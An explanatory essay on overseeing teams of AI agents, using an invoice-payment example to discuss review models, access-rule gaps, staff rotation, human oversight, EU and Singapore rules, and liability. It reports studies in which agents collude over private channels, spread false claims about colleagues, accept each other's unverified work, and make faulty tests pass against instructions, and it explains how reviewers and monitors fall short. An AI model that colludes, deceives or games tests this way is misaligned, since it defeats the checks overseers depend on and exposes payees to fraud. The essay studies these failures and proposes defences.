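The second party in L3M's reviews is a model without tools that reads the proposed action and the agent's stated reason, then judges whether the action is safe. If it objects and the two models still disagree after a further exchange, the software asks a human. The reviewer is a smaller model by default, or the agent's own model if nobody has configured a smaller one, so it may not judge independently even though its role is separate. It may also lack information, since the agent's reason can omit where a value came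 from. Eisenach and colleagues therefore treat the review as an extra precaution and rely on permissions to limit what the agent can do.

L3M also ties some approvals to exact content. An agent may edit a build file, which contains commands for assembling a program, but only a human can approve it. The software stores a fingerprint of the version the human read, so any later edit cancels the approval. The invoice team needs the same protection, because otherwise A could replace a genuine account number after B approves it and before C pays.

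### Problems that access rules haven't solved

The history-based rule is simple to state, but an agent team can lose track of the history it depends on. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that check an agent's proposed action against earlier events. One of them, VIGIL, checks the order of events and where values came from. Such systems can enforce a rule only if they observe all the relevant actions. If A prepares some invoices by emailing a spreadsheet to the bank, the history will have gaps.

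Restrictions can also be lost when one system passes a permission to another. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send a certain summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would still let the agent write to Bob. In the same way, "A may approve invoices it didn't prepare" could become "A may approve invoices" by the time the request reaches the payment system. Linking permissions to roles makes this mistake more likely, because a role defines what A can do in general, not whether A prepared a particular invoice. The payment system has to receive the record of who prepared the invoice, or another program has to check that record before the request arrives.

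Deciding what counts as the same item can be hard. Software usually recognizes a repeated request by its identifying number, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent whose request times out may rewrite it, split it in two or switch to another tool. Suppose A enters the $4,800 invoice, receives no response and asks C to enter it again as two invoices for $2,400. C is now the recorded preparer of two new items, and A can approve both. This can happen without A intending any fraud. The company could link all requests to the supplier's original invoice number, though a forged invoice may have a number nobody has seen before.

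Agents acting at the same time can together break a limit that each obeys on its own. Zhou and Zhang imagine a task that allows one purchase, with two agents that each have permission to buy one item. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system must check the shared limit and reserve part of it in a single step, before either agent acts. A history-based rule needs the same care. If A's preparation takes a few seconds to reach the record, A's approval could arrive while the history still shows no conflict. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues name limiting combined actions and enforcing rules at the moment of action as the main unsolved problems.

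Changing an agent's role also doesn't cancel what it has already started. If the orchestrator removes C as payer, the bank may still carry out a payment that C submitted a minute earlier. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of such a request until its outcome is known. The new payer should check that record before paying the invoice.

### Delay, blocked work and too few eligible agents

Checking the history should take only milliseconds, judging by the test that Nian and colleagues ran. It takes B much longer to reread the original invoice and the supplier file, and waiting for a person takes longer still. The delay is less of a problem for an invoice due next week than for work where public safety depends on an immediate response. In its control on two-person approval, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, NIST tells organizations to consider the risks of requiring a second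 approval for that kind of urgent work.

Frequent requests for approval are also a burden. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several related actions within explicit limits. The manager might approve a new supplier's account once and let agents use it for invoices up to $5,000, until someone changes the account.

Stricter rules also block more work when agents are unavailable. Suppose each of the three agents is free 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the company wants to process each invoice immediately. If every invoice needs three different agents, all three must be free:

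0.95³ = 0.857

About 128 of the 900 invoices would have to wait. A static rule with one agent per role gives the same result. If the rule only requires the approver to differ from the preparer, any two agents are enough. At least two are free 99.3 percent of the time, so only about seven invoices would have to wait. These figures assume that the agents' delays have separate causes. If all three agents use one provider's model and it goes down, no invoice gets through under any rule.

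Some designers accept blocked work as the safer outcome. When L3M runs without a human present and the agent and reviewer can't agree, it rejects the action by default. The company can choose to approve such actions automatically, but that removes the last check on actions the two models disagreed about.

A small firm may have too few employees to avoid giving one person two conflicting jobs, but a company that needs more agents can start another copy of B in seconds, give it a new account and satisfy every rule in this section. The company is still short of approvers with different information or judgment, such as a model that makes different mistakes or an employee who can phone the supplier. The manager can reserve them for invoices with new bank accounts, where a copy of A is least likely to notice what A missed.

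## Collusion between agents, and whether rotating roles prevents it

Access rules that bar an agent from approving its own work offer little protection if two agents cooperate to get around them. Agents collude when they coordinate for an end that conflicts with the team's assigned goal. In the invoice team, A might enter amounts carelessly and B might approve them unread, because both score well when invoices move quickly. Some employers rotate human staff to prevent such arrangements, and laboratory experiments on bribery suggest that rotation works. The evidence for AI agents is less encouraging, because a new partner doesn't reliably stop an agent that still benefits from the arrangement and remembers how it worked. Moving agents around can also spread bad habits.

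### Measuring collusion as a loss to the team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, first released in February 2026 and since revised) gives agents a shared job that software can score. In one setting, agents divide up software tickets. The team earns points for finishing more tickets and more urgent ones, and loses points when an agent takes a ticket it lacks the skills for or when two agents claim the same one. In the other settings, agents schedule hospital patients or meetings.

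Let F be the team's score, x* the choices the team makes in normal operation, and x̃ the choices it makes when a group of agents coordinates privately. The group is collusive to the degree Δ if

F(x*) − F(x̃) ≥ Δ

If the team normally earns 100 points but earns 88 once two agents coordinate, the loss is 12 points.

A loss alone doesn't show whether agents colluded or were incompetent, and colluders can help themselves without lowering the total. Nakamura and colleagues therefore calculate each agent's regret, which is how many points it gave up by not making its best available choice, given what everyone else did. A group's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the group. If two colluders each gave up 1 point and the other four agents each gave up 4, the colluders' advantage is 3.

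Finally, a language model reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. An auditor needs evidence from both the agents' messages and their actions. Someone who read only the messages would miss agents that favor each other without discussing it, and would accuse agents that make plans but never carry them out.

### A private channel for two agents

The main experiment covered nineteen models. Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they misuse it, and compared the results with those from the same tasks without the channel. They also ran a version in which they told the two agents to maximize their joint reward.

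| Compared with no private channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximize joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first row aren't strong evidence, because about half of the models would show some increase by chance even if the channel had no effect. On average, the pair's advantage rose by 0.31 points, with an uncertainty range from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The message rating did rise reliably, by 0.51 points. Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan in their messages to collude but often choose ordinary actions. Two Kimi-K2 agents told to collude didn't take better choices that were available, and they gained no significant advantage even when they chose before everyone else.

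The rise in the message rating may not mean much either. On one of the judge's scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one of the paper's examples from the private channel, an agent explains which task suits it and suggests avoiding duplicates, as a good colleague would. The channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effect of secrecy. The abstract's claim that most models show a propensity to collude is therefore too strong, at least for actions. GPT-4.1-mini did gain a significant advantage (2.18 points) in a longer test with 50 repetitions, but the researchers picked it for that test because it had already shown a large increase.

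### Powerful roles, connections and two remedies

An agent's role made a large difference to what colluders could achieve. In the hospital setting, one agent distributes scarce supplies. Some groups of agents had instructions to damage the hospital's results even at their own expense. Groups that included the supply agent caused a loss of 0.16 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result, compared with 0.07 to 0.20 for groups of department agents only.

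Rotating the supply role wouldn't reduce this danger on average. Suppose two of ten agents collude. If the role is fixed, there is a one-in-five chance that a colluder holds it all the time, and if all ten take equal turns, colluders will hold it a fifth of the time. But rotation would let a manager compare the hospital's results under different holders, which might expose the colluders.

The results also depended on which agents could talk to each other. The pair with a private channel showed fewer signs of collusion when every agent in the team could talk to every other. In the meeting setting, several agents repeated the same false claim about one colleague's availability, and in most networks belief in the claim grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. When each of them lied about a different colleague instead, the team's schedule suffered more but fewer agents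 believed the lies, especially in networks where everyone was at most two steps apart and could check with a neighbor.

Nakamura and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, a monitor read the private channel and reported any side deals to the whole team. This cut the advantage of agents instructed to collude from 3.80 points to 0.42. In the other, agents could see a reliable record of a colleague's availability, and acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none. The second result supports having B read the supplier file itself.

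*COLOSSEUM* doesn't vary how stable the roles are, so it can't show whether rotation helps. Each run also ends after one allocation of work, so two agents have no time to build a relationship that rotation could break.

### Bribery experiments with rotated officials

The best-known human experiment on rotation is in Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999), published in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, played a firm or a public official for 30 rounds. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

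1. The firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost 2 talers.
2. If the official accepted, the official received three times the amount. There was then a 0.3 percent chance that both players lost everything they had earned.
3. The official chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, and a harmful one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. The harmful decision also cost each of the 16 other participants 3 talers.

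Suppose the firm pays the official 6 talers and the official makes the harmful decision. The firm and the official each end the round with 48 talers instead of 36, and the other players lose 48 talers in total. But an official who takes the bribe and then decides honestly ends the round with 54, so a selfish official needs the prospect of future bribes to keep the bargain.

Abbink gave players a randomly chosen partner in every round and compared them with fixed pairs from an earlier experiment that used the same game.

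| | Fixed pairs | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Harmful decisions | 43.3% of rounds | 14.3% of rounds |

With rotation, harmful decisions fell by two-thirds, partly because firms offered less and partly because officials who had received an offer were less likely to return the favor. But players couldn't recognize a partner they had met before, so the experiment tested rotation and anonymity together. In a real office, the official knows the firm's name and may have heard about it from colleagues.

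Later experiments found that rotation reduced corruption among officials, but they differed on whether firms offered fewer bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning favors. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries returned favors less often to strangers. German participants playing firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, while Chinese participants reacted differently.

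Field evidence is harder to get because, as Abbink points out, bribery is difficult to measure before and after a reform, and governments often introduce rotation after a scandal, when everyone is already more careful. Rotation also has drawbacks that the experiment left out. Officials need more training and perhaps higher pay to cover several jobs, and they know less about the cases in front of them. Agents avoid most of the extra training, but an approver that has handled a supplier's invoices for a year, and remembers them, may notice an odd one that a newcomer would approve.

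### Why a large pool of partners can break a corrupt bargain

A calculation with invented payoffs illustrates why rotation might work. Suppose two agents agree to approve each other's invoices unread. Each earns 3 points per job while the agreement lasts. An agent that gets its own invoices approved and then reports its partner's earns 5 points once. After that, each earns 1 point whenever the two work together. A point in the next job is worth 0.9 of a point now.

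In a fixed pair, keeping the bargain forever is worth

3 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9² + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

and betraying the partner is worth

5 + 1 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 + 9 = 14

so the bargain survives.

Now suppose each agent gets a random partner for every job from a pool of n agents, and only the betrayed partner remembers the betrayal. The traitor still gains 5 − 3 = 2 points at once. It loses 3 − 1 = 2 points each time it meets that partner again, which happens in any later job with a probability of 1/(n − 1). All later jobs together carry a weight of 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, so the expected loss is

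2 × 9 / (n − 1) = 18 / (n − 1)

| Agents in the pool | Chance that the next partner is the same | Gain from betrayal | Expected later loss | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a fixed pair) | 1 | 2 | 18 | Survives |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 | 9 | Survives |
| 6 | 1/5 | 2 | 3.6 | Survives |
| 11 | 1/10 | 2 | 1.8 | Fails |

With these payoffs, rotation prevents collusion only in a pool of more than ten agents. Rotating A, B and C among the three invoice jobs would do almost nothing, because the same three agents keep meeting.

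Rotating roles could even make collusion easier. If agent A always prepares invoices and agent B always approves them, A has no approvals to give B in return for a favor. Once they swap jobs, each can return the other's favors. They also still work together after the swap, so a manager who wants to break up pairs should change the agents' partners.

### How memory, reputation and identical models restore the bargain

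The bargain fails among 11 agents because a traitor rarely meets its victim again. If all the agents can read a shared memory that names the traitor, and all refuse to deal with it, the traitor's expected loss returns to 18 points, however large the pool is. Even if the victim warns only one colleague, two of the traitor's ten possible partners will punish it, and its expected loss of 18 × 2/10 = 3.6 points is enough to sustain the bargain.

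A public reputation score could have the same effect if it marks down agents that report their partners. An honest team needs records too, but the trace that lets an auditor find a bad approver could also let colluders find out who reported them. The manager should let auditors read the full trace and show agents only what they need for their work.

Even private memory may be enough to sustain cooperation. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, gave an example of a community that keeps cooperating although each member knows only its own experience. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe the mechanism as a kind of contagion. A player who meets a traitor stops cooperating with every later partner, those partners do the same, and eventually the traitor meets partners who won't cooperate. The result for 11 agents therefore depends on the assumption that victims punish only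 the agent that betrayed them.

The calculation also assumes that an agent can break the bargain while its partner keeps it. If two copies of one model always make the same choice, they either both keep the bargain and earn 3 points each or both break it and earn 1 each. Neither can earn the 5 points for betrayal, so the bargain can hold even between copies that will never meet again. Real copies don't always make the same choice, but a model that is willing to approve one copy's work without reading it will probably do the same for other copies.

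Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, warn that instances of the same model may settle on the same strategy more easily. They propose mixing models and rotating agents' partners, model versions and overseers, but they don't test rotation.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that not every difference between models reduces collusion. In the study, language models acted as competing sellers and set prices. Two similar, patient agents ended up charging 22 percent more than the competitive price. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed this markup (21 percent), because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Giving one agent less data about its rival's prices reduced the markup to 7 percent, and pairing a language model with a simpler learning program reduced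 it to between 2 and 8 percent. The markup was 36 percent with three sellers and 3 percent with five, so adding sellers helped only once there were enough of them. Competing sellers have different incentives from teammates, so the exact figures may not apply to an invoice team.

### Replacing one colluding agent

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on changing an agent's partner. Two agents each check a piece of code and then accept or reject the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete log, but the logs are far too long for the channel between them, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. The agents earn points for verdicts that match whether the work was done correctly, which usually favors accepting. Many pairs learn to accept each other's summaries.

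Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted in two rounds. Cahyono collected 15 such histories from each of three models and restarted each one under different conditions. In some runs, a new agent with no memory replaced one of the two.

When the reward stopped at the same time, the replacement ended the collusion. The newcomer never accepted unverified work, although the remaining agent still did so in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion often came back within five rounds:

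| Runs in which collusion returned, reward still paid | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colluder stayed, one newcomer | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Two newcomers | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents, collusion was much more likely to return when one agent had colluded before. DeepSeek agents colluded quickly even when both were new, so experience couldn't make a difference. Collusion still returned in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

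A company that rotates partners would probably do worse than this. Cahyono's newcomers started fresh, but a new partner from elsewhere in the company may have learned to collude in its previous pair. If both agents keep their memories, neither has to learn to collude again. Clearing both memories ended the collusion for all three models once the reward had stopped, but clearing only part of the memory usually didn't.

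Clearing every agent's memory between jobs has the same purpose as rotation and may be simpler. But while the reward for colluding remains, agents can learn to collude again, as the two DeepSeek newcomers did every time.

Removing the cause of the collusion worked better. When Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit through the channel and then planted faulty work, former colluders accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. In the invoice team, a rule might require B to confirm every new bank account by phone, although B has no phone. If the manager also rewards speed, B will probably learn to skip the rule. Giving B a way to call suppliers would help more than replacing A.

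This was a mild kind of collusion, because the agents were breaking a rule they couldn't follow and much of the work they accepted may have been correct. The result might not apply to agents that knowingly approve bad work.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Bad behavior can also spread among agents without any agreement between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

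Agents running the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated in 7 percent of cases when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents copied the cheat partly because the record marked it "accepted". In one test, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the approval. But even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats from the start, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents may have learned how to cheat from the record, as well as taking it as permission.

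Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors, with no labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. This comparison alone doesn't prove that neighbors caused the cheating, since some agents cheated before any neighbor had, but the tests with planted records support that explanation.

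Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating in the networks, from 30 percent to 12 percent. They worked much less well once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, and 82 percent of agents then cheated despite a warning.

These agents were copying one another and had no agreement to protect. Rotation breaks up a corrupt bargain by making partners less able to reward or punish each other, but an agent that copies its partner's cheating doesn't depend on that partner for anything. Rotation may only expose more agents to the cheating. Suppose a team of twelve works in six fixed pairs and one agent cheats. Only its partner sees the cheating. If the pairs instead change after every job and every agent that sees cheating copies it, there could be two cheaters after one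 job, four after two and eight after three.

In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34 percent of agents when links were random and 26 percent when an agent's neighbors were mostly neighbors of one another. Wider contact may therefore help cheating spread, but the experiment was too small to establish this difference. It also didn't test rotation, because the links stayed the same throughout each run.

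Whether a rotated agent carries a habit of cheating to its new team depends on its memory. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. So clearing an agent's memory before moving it should remove most of the habit. But the agent can pick it up again if the new team's record contains an accepted cheat.

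*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating can pass from one coding agent to another and can also steer tasks towards the agents that cheat. An orchestrator that assigns roles by past test scores might make a cheater the team's reviewer, whose verdicts every other agent reads.

### An experiment to separate the two effects

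A simple comparison of fixed and rotating pairs would mix the benefit of breaking up bargains with the harm of wider exposure. Three groups could separate them:

| Group | Partner | Other agents' work it reads before each job |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same throughout | None |
| Fixed, with outside work | The same throughout | The last job of a different agent each time |
| Rotating | A different agent each time | The last job of its new partner |

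Agents in the last two groups see the work of the same number of strangers, but only the rotating agents have to work with them. Comparing the two fixed groups would therefore measure the effect of seeing strangers' work, and comparing the last two groups would measure the effect of breaking up pairs.

The researchers could use Cahyono's method of saving histories so that every group starts with the same pairs, some of which already collude. They should count how often partners accept each other's bad work, and give each agent a new problem to solve alone to see whether it has picked up the habit of cheating. Roles should stay fixed in all three groups, since swapping roles gives agents new ways to trade favors. Repeating the experiment with memories cleared between jobs would show whether rotating partners has any effect beyond that of clearing memories. The pool should have well over ten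 agents, because in a team of three an agent would get its old partner back half the time.

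## Human oversight and legal responsibility when agents reassign work

A company can stop self-approval and collusion only if a person notices them, halts the payments and changes the rules. Someone also has to pay for the damage, and these responsibilities may fall to different parties. In the invoice team, the finance manager can inspect the trace, an IT administrator may control the switch that halts payments, and the company owes the real supplier $4,800.

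IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, describes how the accounting firm PwC divides human duties for three agents that draft reports. A use-case owner is accountable for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain and monitor the software, and users check each draft. Because these duties belong to people, they would stay the same if the three agents swapped jobs, though a person assigned a duty may not have time to carry it out.

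### When approvals outrun checking

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, consider software teams in which agents write code, automated tests check it and a person approves it. Authority is the formal right to make a binding decision. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision does and how it could go wrong. A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D if

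Occurred(D) and, for every E, not [Authority(E, D) and Capacity(E, D)]

where E can be any person or other entity. In words, the decision took effect, but nobody had both the right to approve it and the ability to understand it.

The argument is that reviewers can understand what they approve as long as the number of decisions needing approval each day is no larger than the number a person can properly check. Once it exceeds some multiple of that number, reviewers stop examining the work and rely on substitutes, such as a row of green test results. The approval record doesn't show whether they examined the work.

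Suppose the finance manager has six hours a day for approving payments and needs six minutes to check one properly, so H is 60.

| Payments per day (G) | G divided by H | Time available for each | Share the manager can check properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.67 | 9 minutes | 100% |
| 60 | 1 | 6 minutes | 100% |
| 120 | 2 | 3 minutes | 50% |
| 300 | 5 | 72 seconds | 20% |

Changing roles can lower H. If the manager needs another two minutes to find out which agents prepared and approved each payment, a proper check takes eight minutes and H falls to 45.

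Romanchuk and Bondar argue that automated checks meant to close the gap can widen it. Suppose the company adds ten automated checks and expects the manager to look at the results for all 300 payments, at a minute per payment. That takes five of the manager's six hours, leaving time to check only ten payments properly instead of 60. Romanchuk and Bondar add that reviewers who get used to reading test results gradually stop opening the original work.

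Some automated checks also verify very little. In one example, software accepts an agent's work if the output contains the words "tests: pass", whether or not any tests ran. After an accident, the reviewer can point to the passing checks, but the orchestrator confirmed only that the agent had reported finishing.

### Sampling and review by risk

Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion depends on agents being able to produce more decisions than people can check, the company valuing speed over careful review, and a person having to sign off each decision. It also depends on authority attaching to single decisions, with nobody responsible for a whole batch. They offer no measurements and argue that none are needed, because the rate at which agents produce decisions (G) can always outgrow a fixed human capacity to check them (H). That is true, but a company can change the other conditions.

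They also claim that once G is too high, not even part of the work can be properly checked. This is less convincing, since a manager who has time to check only 60 of 300 payments can check those 60 properly and openly acknowledge that the other 240 are unread.

If the manager picks those 60 at random, a single forged invoice has an 80 percent chance of being missed. Sampling is much better at catching a repeated error. If B has stopped comparing account numbers and 15 of the day's 300 payments are wrong, the sample has about a 97 percent chance of including at least one. The manager can then halt payments and fix the approver, though money already sent may be lost.

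Reviewing payments by risk protects against a single forgery. Suppose 30 of the 300 payments go to new bank accounts. The manager spends three hours checking all of these before C pays them, and the other three hours checking 30 of the remaining 270. The $4,800 invoice would get a proper check because its account number is new. A rule that covered only payments over $5,000 would have missed it. However, an ordinary payment's chance of being checked falls from 20 to 11 percent, and a fraudster who has already changed the supplier file can make a forged invoice look ordinary.

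Dayos, a software firm described by IMDA, works this way. It scored its types of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. Agents don't touch the riskiest 10 percent. The case study gives the money saved but no error rates, so it shows that the arrangement is workable but not how safe it is.

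A manager who checks only a sample of the 300 payments can't honestly claim to have approved each one, but can understand and answer for the rule for choosing which ones to check. Romanchuk and Bondar accept this kind of solution, in which someone takes responsibility for a batch or a whole system, including the errors that get through. Their other options are to slow the agents down, or to let the system decide and hold the organization liable. Their argument is therefore strong against requiring a signature on every payment, but not against human oversight in general.

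A company can also look for signs that approval has become a formality. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how long they take. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, because the agents may be making few mistakes. Planting a few invoices with known errors would be a better test of whether reviewers are checking the work.

Sometimes it is better to use fewer agents. Tomašev and colleagues point out that careful monitoring raises the cost of delegating high-stakes work to AI, and having a person do the work may then be cheaper.

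### Why developers may split the work too finely

Developers decide how many handoffs a workflow contains, and a manager who later reviews the work has to deal with all of them. *The Price of Over-Delegation* (Hoshino, ICML 2026) models the developer's choice of where to divide a workflow. Each handoff can lose context, add to the cost of an audit and make it less clear who is responsible, and people other than the developer bear part of the resulting burden.

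The model is a Stackelberg game in which a regulator moves first by setting γ, the share of the handoff costs that developers must bear. The developers respond by choosing where to place boundaries in a sequential workflow. For every γ above 0, their choices form an exact potential game, meaning that when one developer alone changes a choice, a single function changes by exactly as much as that developer's payoff. Hoshino proves that if γ is below 1, developers divide the work among more agents than is best for everyone.

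For example, suppose each handoff costs $6,000 a year in total, and the first five would bring the developer gains of $10,000, $7,000, $5,000, $3,000 and $1,000. Only the first two are worth their full cost, and their net benefit is $5,000. A developer who bears 40 percent of the cost pays $2,400 per handoff and will add four. The gains then total $25,000 and the costs $24,000, so the net benefit falls from $5,000 to $1,000.

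Making the developer bear the whole cost (γ = 1) would correct this if enforcement were free. In this example, any share above five-sixths would also work, because a developer can't add a fraction of a handoff. Hoshino lets the number of handoffs vary smoothly, which gives a single equilibrium but also means that even a small shortfall in liability leads to some extra splitting.

But enforcement costs money, since courts and inspectors have to establish what happened. The best share γ* is the point at which the benefit of a slightly higher share equals the extra cost of enforcing it. In a simple version, let the loss from excess splitting be 5(1 − γ)² and the cost of enforcement be kγ. The total is lowest when

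10(1 − γ*) = k, so γ* = 1 − k/10

If k is 2, the best share is 0.8 and the remaining loss from splitting is 0.2. If better records halve k to 1, the best share rises to 0.9 and the loss falls by three quarters, to 0.05. Hoshino's general result has the same form, with the remaining loss proportional to the square of the enforcement cost, which is an argument for cheap, reliable records of handoffs.

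The model assumes that developers respond to costs, that a regulator can set and enforce a share, and that the workflow is sequential. The invoice workflow is sequential, and Bu and colleagues' experiments support the premise that handoffs can lose information. But if an orchestrator divides the work at runtime, the developer chooses only the orchestrator's instructions and limits. Liability could still encourage the developer to cap the number of handoffs.

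Some handoffs are meant to prevent harm, such as when a preparer passes work to an approver who checks it for fraud. A developer who pays for every handoff but not for undetected fraud might merge the two roles. Liability therefore has to cover the harm from missing checks as well as the cost of handoffs.

### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies its rules on logging and human oversight to systems it classes as high-risk. A team of agents that screens job applicants would normally be in this class. The invoice team probably wouldn't be, so the finance manager could use these rules as a model but probably doesn't have to follow them.

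They also don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The regulation left Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events specified are those that help identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*).

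Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too readily, override its output and stop it.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months may be too short if a rejected applicant takes longer to bring a claim.

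Articles 14 and 26 together require human overseers to have both authority and capacity, a combination no one has in a responsibility vacuum. But they don't limit how many decisions one person may oversee, so a company could appoint a well-trained recruiter and then send that person 300 rejections a day to approve.

None of these articles mentions agents that change roles during operation. A role change might count as a substantial modification if the provider hadn't planned for it and it affected compliance, but routine reassignment by an orchestrator probably wouldn't. The 2026 regulation names "Agentic AI", but only in a list of technologies that defines which systems an assessment body may assess. The regulation also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. A company that bought a team of recruiting agents with fixed roles and later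 let an orchestrator reassign them could therefore lose its exemption.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough to comply with Article 12, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. This is a sensible reading of Article 12's purpose, since a log that omits who was supposed to check an application can hide why it was wrongly rejected. But Article 12 doesn't list roles among the things to record, so a regulator might accept logs that leave them out.

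### What Singapore's framework adds

Singapore's framework deals with agents more directly. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance for companies. The government launched it in January 2026 and published version 1.5 on May 20.

IMDA recommends that every agent have its own verifiable identity, linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Companies should record delegations of authority and make sure nobody can delete failure logs. They should also require human approval for irreversible actions, including payments, and if the responsible person can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

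IMDA's framework notes that changing workflows make it harder to assign responsibility, and that agents may need permissions that vary with the task. It also tells companies to record the "capacities" in which an agent acts. Its example is an agent acting independently or on behalf of a particular user, which isn't the same as switching from preparer to approver. The advice on reviewing changes covers matters such as new models, modified tools and adjustments to an agent's autonomy. A company could extend both recommendations to role changes, but the framework doesn't specify what to record when an orchestrator moves an approval from B to C.

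Linking an agent to a supervising agent is also risky. If B's record leads only to the orchestrator, an investigator still has to find the person who answers for the orchestrator.

### Proving which agent caused the harm

Tort law covers harms such as those caused by negligence or defective products. An agent can't be a defendant, whatever role it held, so people and companies have to pay. In the original example, one company runs A, B and C, so the supplier doesn't have to show which agent made the mistake.

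The problem is harder if the agents come from different companies. Suppose X supplies the preparer, Y the approver and Z the payer, and an orchestrator picked them for this invoice. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, explains why several established legal doctrines fit such a chain badly:

- Product liability has rules for component parts, but they assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Here software assembled the "product" at runtime.
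- *Respondeat superior* makes an employer or other principal answer for an agent's actions. It requires someone who authorized those actions, and no person chose X, Y and Z.
- Several wrongdoers can share liability for one harm, but a court needs evidence of what each contributed. Without a record of each handoff, it has no basis for dividing the blame.

Automated fault-finding can't fill this gap, because even the best models identify the wrong agent in a substantial share of failures. Some agent toolkits, such as OpenAI's, record exchanges between agents by default, so Srinivasan's description of these exchanges as typically unlogged is too broad. However, a trace held by X may show little about what happened inside Y's system.

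California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan notes that this doesn't settle how X, Y and Z should divide the damages. Lawmakers could let the victim collect the full amount from any of them, divide it by fault, or presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The first and last options would help a victim who can't obtain the logs. Srinivasan also wants mandatory records at every handoff, showing which agent acted, what it received and produced, and who built it.

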